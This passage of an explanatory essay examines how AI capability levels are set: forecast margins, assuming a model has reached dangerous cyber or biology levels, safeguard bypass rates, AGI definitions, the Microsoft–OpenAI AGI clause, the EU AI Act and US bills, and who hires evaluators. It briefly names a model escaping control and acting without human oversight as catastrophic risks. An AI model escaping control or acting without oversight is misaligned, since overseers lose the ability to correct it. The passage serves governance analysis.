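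Mythos Preview departed from the trend set by earlier models. In April, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the faster rise would continue. By September it had more models to compare, and it concluded that the jump had been a single event that moved the whole line up without making it steeper. A margin based on the earlier models' small departures from the line would probably have been too narrow for Mythos Preview.

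The index's estimates are also less certain on the high side, which is the side that matters for an upper bound. Mythos 5.1 scores 162.0, with a 95 percent interval from 158.2 to 169.0, so the interval extends 3.8 points below the score and 7.0 above it. The intervals for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are lopsided in the same way. The likely reason is a shortage of hard benchmarks. The index provides little information about ability above the level of the hardest tests, just as a perfect score gives no finite estimate of ability.

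Forecasts are still useful. A company that plans to train a much larger model has no other evidence about that model's ability, and a forecast that puts the model far below a threshold is reassuring. As the forecast approaches the threshold, the result depends more on how large a margin someone chooses.

### Assuming the level

Another response is to stop trying to prove that a model is below a level and protect it as if it had reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) provides an example. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level.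 It tightened security and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

Within about a month, OpenAI had decided that the model, by then called GPT-6 Astra, did reach the Critical level. OpenAI released it with stronger restrictions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). If the company had waited for proof, its staff would have spent those weeks working on a Critical model under weaker security.

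Anthropic has done the same in biology. A model meets its lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the mark of 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether the model passes the threshold, and treats the model as if it does.

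A model crosses the company's higher threshold if it can replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 can't. None of its expert testers has yet given any model the top rating, which means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. An exercise in protecting crops from an engineered disease was less reassuring. Five biologists each worked with the model, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two specialists' plans from the other three. Despite its judgment, Anthropic restricted access to some biology research.

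The case for this policy is that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is a much worse mistake than adding them to a harmless one. The first could lead to deaths, while the second deprives some biologists of a useful tool. Once the safeguards are in place, evaluators can also spend less time arguing about which side of the line a model is on.

Assuming that a model has any ability that can't be ruled out isn't a complete answer, because no test can fully rule out any level. A company that always did this would have to treat all its models as capable of anything, so someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to justify the assumption. The policy also requires safeguards that work at the assumed level. In its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic described a level at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research and said it had not yet worked out the necessary safeguards in detail.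 If a model might be at such a level, the cautious assumption would mean stopping work on it. Companies will be tempted to redefine the level instead. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects them to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

The safeguards also need an upper bound on how often people get past them. Anthropic believes that bypassing its protections against hacking is extremely difficult but not impossible. If testers make 3,000 independent attempts and all of them fail, the upper bound is one success in 1,000 attempts, so if attackers try a million times, as many as 1,000 of their attempts could work. Safeguards have one advantage over a bound on ability, because if the company notices that someone has got through, it can block the method and ban the account, provided nobody has stolen a copy of the model.

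## How do published definitions, contracts and laws set a level above human performance?

AI developers choose the thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Researchers have also had to set levels of AI ability to define their terms, business partners to decide when parts of a contract end, and legislators to choose which models a law covers. Many of their texts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that does most mental work about as well as people, or superintelligence, which does it better than anyone.

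### Better than everyone

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes grading AI systems by percentile. A Competent system does at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. An Expert system reaches the 90th percentile, a Virtuoso the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Narrow and general systems are graded separately, so Stockfish counts as Superhuman at chess, but only a system that is Superhuman across a wide range of tasks would be a superintelligence.

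An evaluator can estimate the 99th percentile by testing several hundred skilled people. The top level is much harder to establish, because the best person may not be in the sample. Chess is an exception, since the best players are known and can play against the program. On an ordinary accounting test, a single accountant with a perfect score would make the top level impossible to reach, because no system could score higher.

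*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a lower standard, defining AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its score covers ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth 10 percent. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and neither scored any points for storing new long-term memories.

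Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to define human-level AI, so they deliberately left out what they call a "superhuman aggregate" of many people's knowledge. Their score can show that a system falls short of the human level, and where, but not how far it exceeds that level. GPT-5 already had full marks on the mathematics part in 2025, so the Claude model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis a year later couldn't score any higher on it.

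It is also unclear how many people would reach 100 percent. The sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. To find out how many of them count as generally intelligent, someone would have to give a sample of them the whole set of tasks.

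### A perfect system against a nearly perfect team

A level above human experts needs a rule for how far ahead the system has to be. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a statistical one. To count as superintelligent, a system must beat teams of human experts in every family of tasks by a margin of, for example, 2, where

margin = (system's average score − experts' average score) / standard error

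and the standard error is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The system must also meet other conditions, including low cost and self-improvement that isn't slowing down in most families.

Scores on each task run from 0 to 1, so a system can't score above 1 however able it is. Suppose a family has 100 pass-or-fail tasks and the system passes them all. Its margin then depends only on how many the experts fail:

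| Tasks the experts fail | Margin of a perfect system | Far enough ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | undefined (0 divided by 0) | No |
| 1 | 1.00 | No |
| 2 | 1.42 | No |
| 3 | 1.75 | No |
| 4 | 2.03 | Yes |
| 10 | 3.32 | Yes |

Even a perfect system fails this part of the test, and so isn't superintelligent, unless the experts fail at least four tasks. The same cutoff applies to any family with ten or more pass-or-fail tasks. Adding tasks therefore helps only if the experts fail some of the new ones. A single family that the experts find easy would disqualify every possible system.

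The rule is too lenient for a very large family of tasks, because the margin measures how confident we can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. If the experts fail four tasks out of 10,000, a system that fails none qualifies with a lead of 0.04 percentage points.

Chance also matters more when a system has to pass in every family. Suppose its true lead is three standard errors in each of 20 families. Its measured lead has an 84 percent chance of being at least two standard errors in any one family, but only about a 3 percent chance of being that large in all 20.

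Chojecki also allows the best automated systems to replace the human experts as the standard. This would be useful for tasks that no person can do, but the standard would rise whenever somebody released a better system.

### OpenAI, Microsoft and the expert panel

For several years, a definition of AGI had financial consequences. Microsoft's 2019 contract with OpenAI, which became public as a trial exhibit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, 2026). If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

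As quoted, the definition doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform, by how much, or how to count "most" work. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* cites a report that a later agreement also required the systems to generate about $100 billion in returns for early investors, an amount accountants could check. According to another account that Willison quotes, the systems only had to be able to generate that much, so checking the condition would require a forecast.

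Profit is a poor measure of ability. A cheap system that answered routine emails for half the world's companies might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at anything difficult, while a system that proved famous theorems might earn very little.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that OpenAI had an obvious incentive to announce it early and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. The companies' new agreement added a check. OpenAI (2025) described the terms on 28 October:

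- If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any developed after AGI.

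The panel could therefore end the payments and Microsoft's access to research, but it couldn't take away the models. It also had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration, so OpenAI still controlled the timing. The announcement didn't specify what evidence the panel would need, who would appoint its members or who would pay them. These details matter a great deal when the two sides benefit from opposite verdicts.

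In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended their agreement again. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap but "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

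Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead, and he is clearly right about the payments. The April announcement doesn't mention the research rights, so the panel may still have a formal role there, though only through 2030 if the earlier terms stand. The companies probably found dates and a cap more practical than a verdict on AGI because neither side can dispute whether a date has passed.

### Compared with the best models

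The European Union's AI Act (2024) compares models with other models instead of with people. It places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. These include models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission decides whether to accept that argument, and can also designate models below the threshold.

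A relative definition like this can't become outdated the way a human standard can, because there will always be a most advanced model. But it doesn't describe what any model can do. Suppose model A is the most advanced in March, and by December several others are far ahead of it. Read literally, the definition covers A in March but not in December, although A has lost none of its abilities, including any ability to help someone make a weapon.

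The presumption based on computing power largely prevents this, because the number of operations used to train A doesn't change. The definition would also cover the most advanced models even if all of them were harmless, and if they all became more dangerous at the same rate, their ranking wouldn't show it.

### Operations, dollars and deaths

Members of the US Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of that version defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure, and contains no comparison with human performance. The strictest duties apply to developers with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years.

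These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the resources used to train a model rather than what it can do. A developer that learned to train an equally able model with a tenth of the computing power could fall below the thresholds. The summary mentions a power to raise them, but none to lower them. The European Commission can adjust its threshold as training becomes more efficient.

The July bill also sets a level by harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a crime, such as a cyberattack, that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Help with weapons counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available, so this part of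 the definition is relative. If anyone could download a model that gave the same help, a developer might argue that its own model added nothing.

Three newer proposals were on the table by December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
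| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |

In Hashim and colleagues' account, none of the three sets its level by comparison with human ability. People appear in them as supervisors. The SAFE AI Act, for example, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, require companies to maintain a specified level of human oversight. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a separate House bill to monitor how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. A system that is worse than the best researchers could still matter under such a law if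 it could work without them.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, or on the inputs to its development. If the points on a capability index aren't equal in size, a cap of five points a year could allow a small improvement at one level and a large one at another. Officials could enforce a limit on computing power by counting operations, but the limit wouldn't stop a company from finding better ways to use those operations.

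Harm seems a better basis for a legal threshold than comparison with people or other models. Fifty deaths will be as serious in 2030 as in 2026, however good people or models are at chemistry by then. But predicting whether a model could contribute to those deaths takes much more judgement than counting operations or marking a test, so it matters more who makes the assessment.

### Who hires the examiner?

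The research definitions have no official certifier. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone assess a system by hand, so a developer could grade its own model. Chojecki asks for hidden test tasks and independent recalculation of key results, but whoever ran the leaderboard would presumably choose who does the recalculation. This matters little while the result is only a label, but the certifier's interests become important once money or permission depends on the result.

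Under the EU's law, developers test their models at their own expense and supply much of the evidence, but the Commission makes the decision. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it selects the scientific panel that can warn it about particular models.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give developers more influence. The government would license private verifiers, but each of the largest developers would retain its own, which presumably means choosing and paying it. The verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. A verifier's report might therefore cost its own client billions of dollars. High-IQ societies had a similar conflict of interest when existing members voted on which tests to accept, though only their prestige was at stake.

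The bill would let verifiers see a developer's unredacted records at any time and bar them from making material misrepresentations in their reports. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who wanted to keep a client could give the developer the benefit of the doubt without misrepresenting anything.

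Supporters of private verifiers argue that competing firms can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a framework that relies on private assessors, counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that at this scale, the government could do the assessments faster and more independently. Competition works less well with so few customers, because losing one would seriously hurt a verifier's business, and a developer could look for a more lenient verifier.

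The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, presumably at public expense, so developers couldn't choose their own evaluators. The government evaluators would depend on their agency's budget and on political appointees rather than on a company's fees. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a government check on new models is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release. The Commerce Department, which would house the regulator, is also responsible for promoting American business.

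Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The companies will therefore hire their own auditors before Congress has passed any of these bills.
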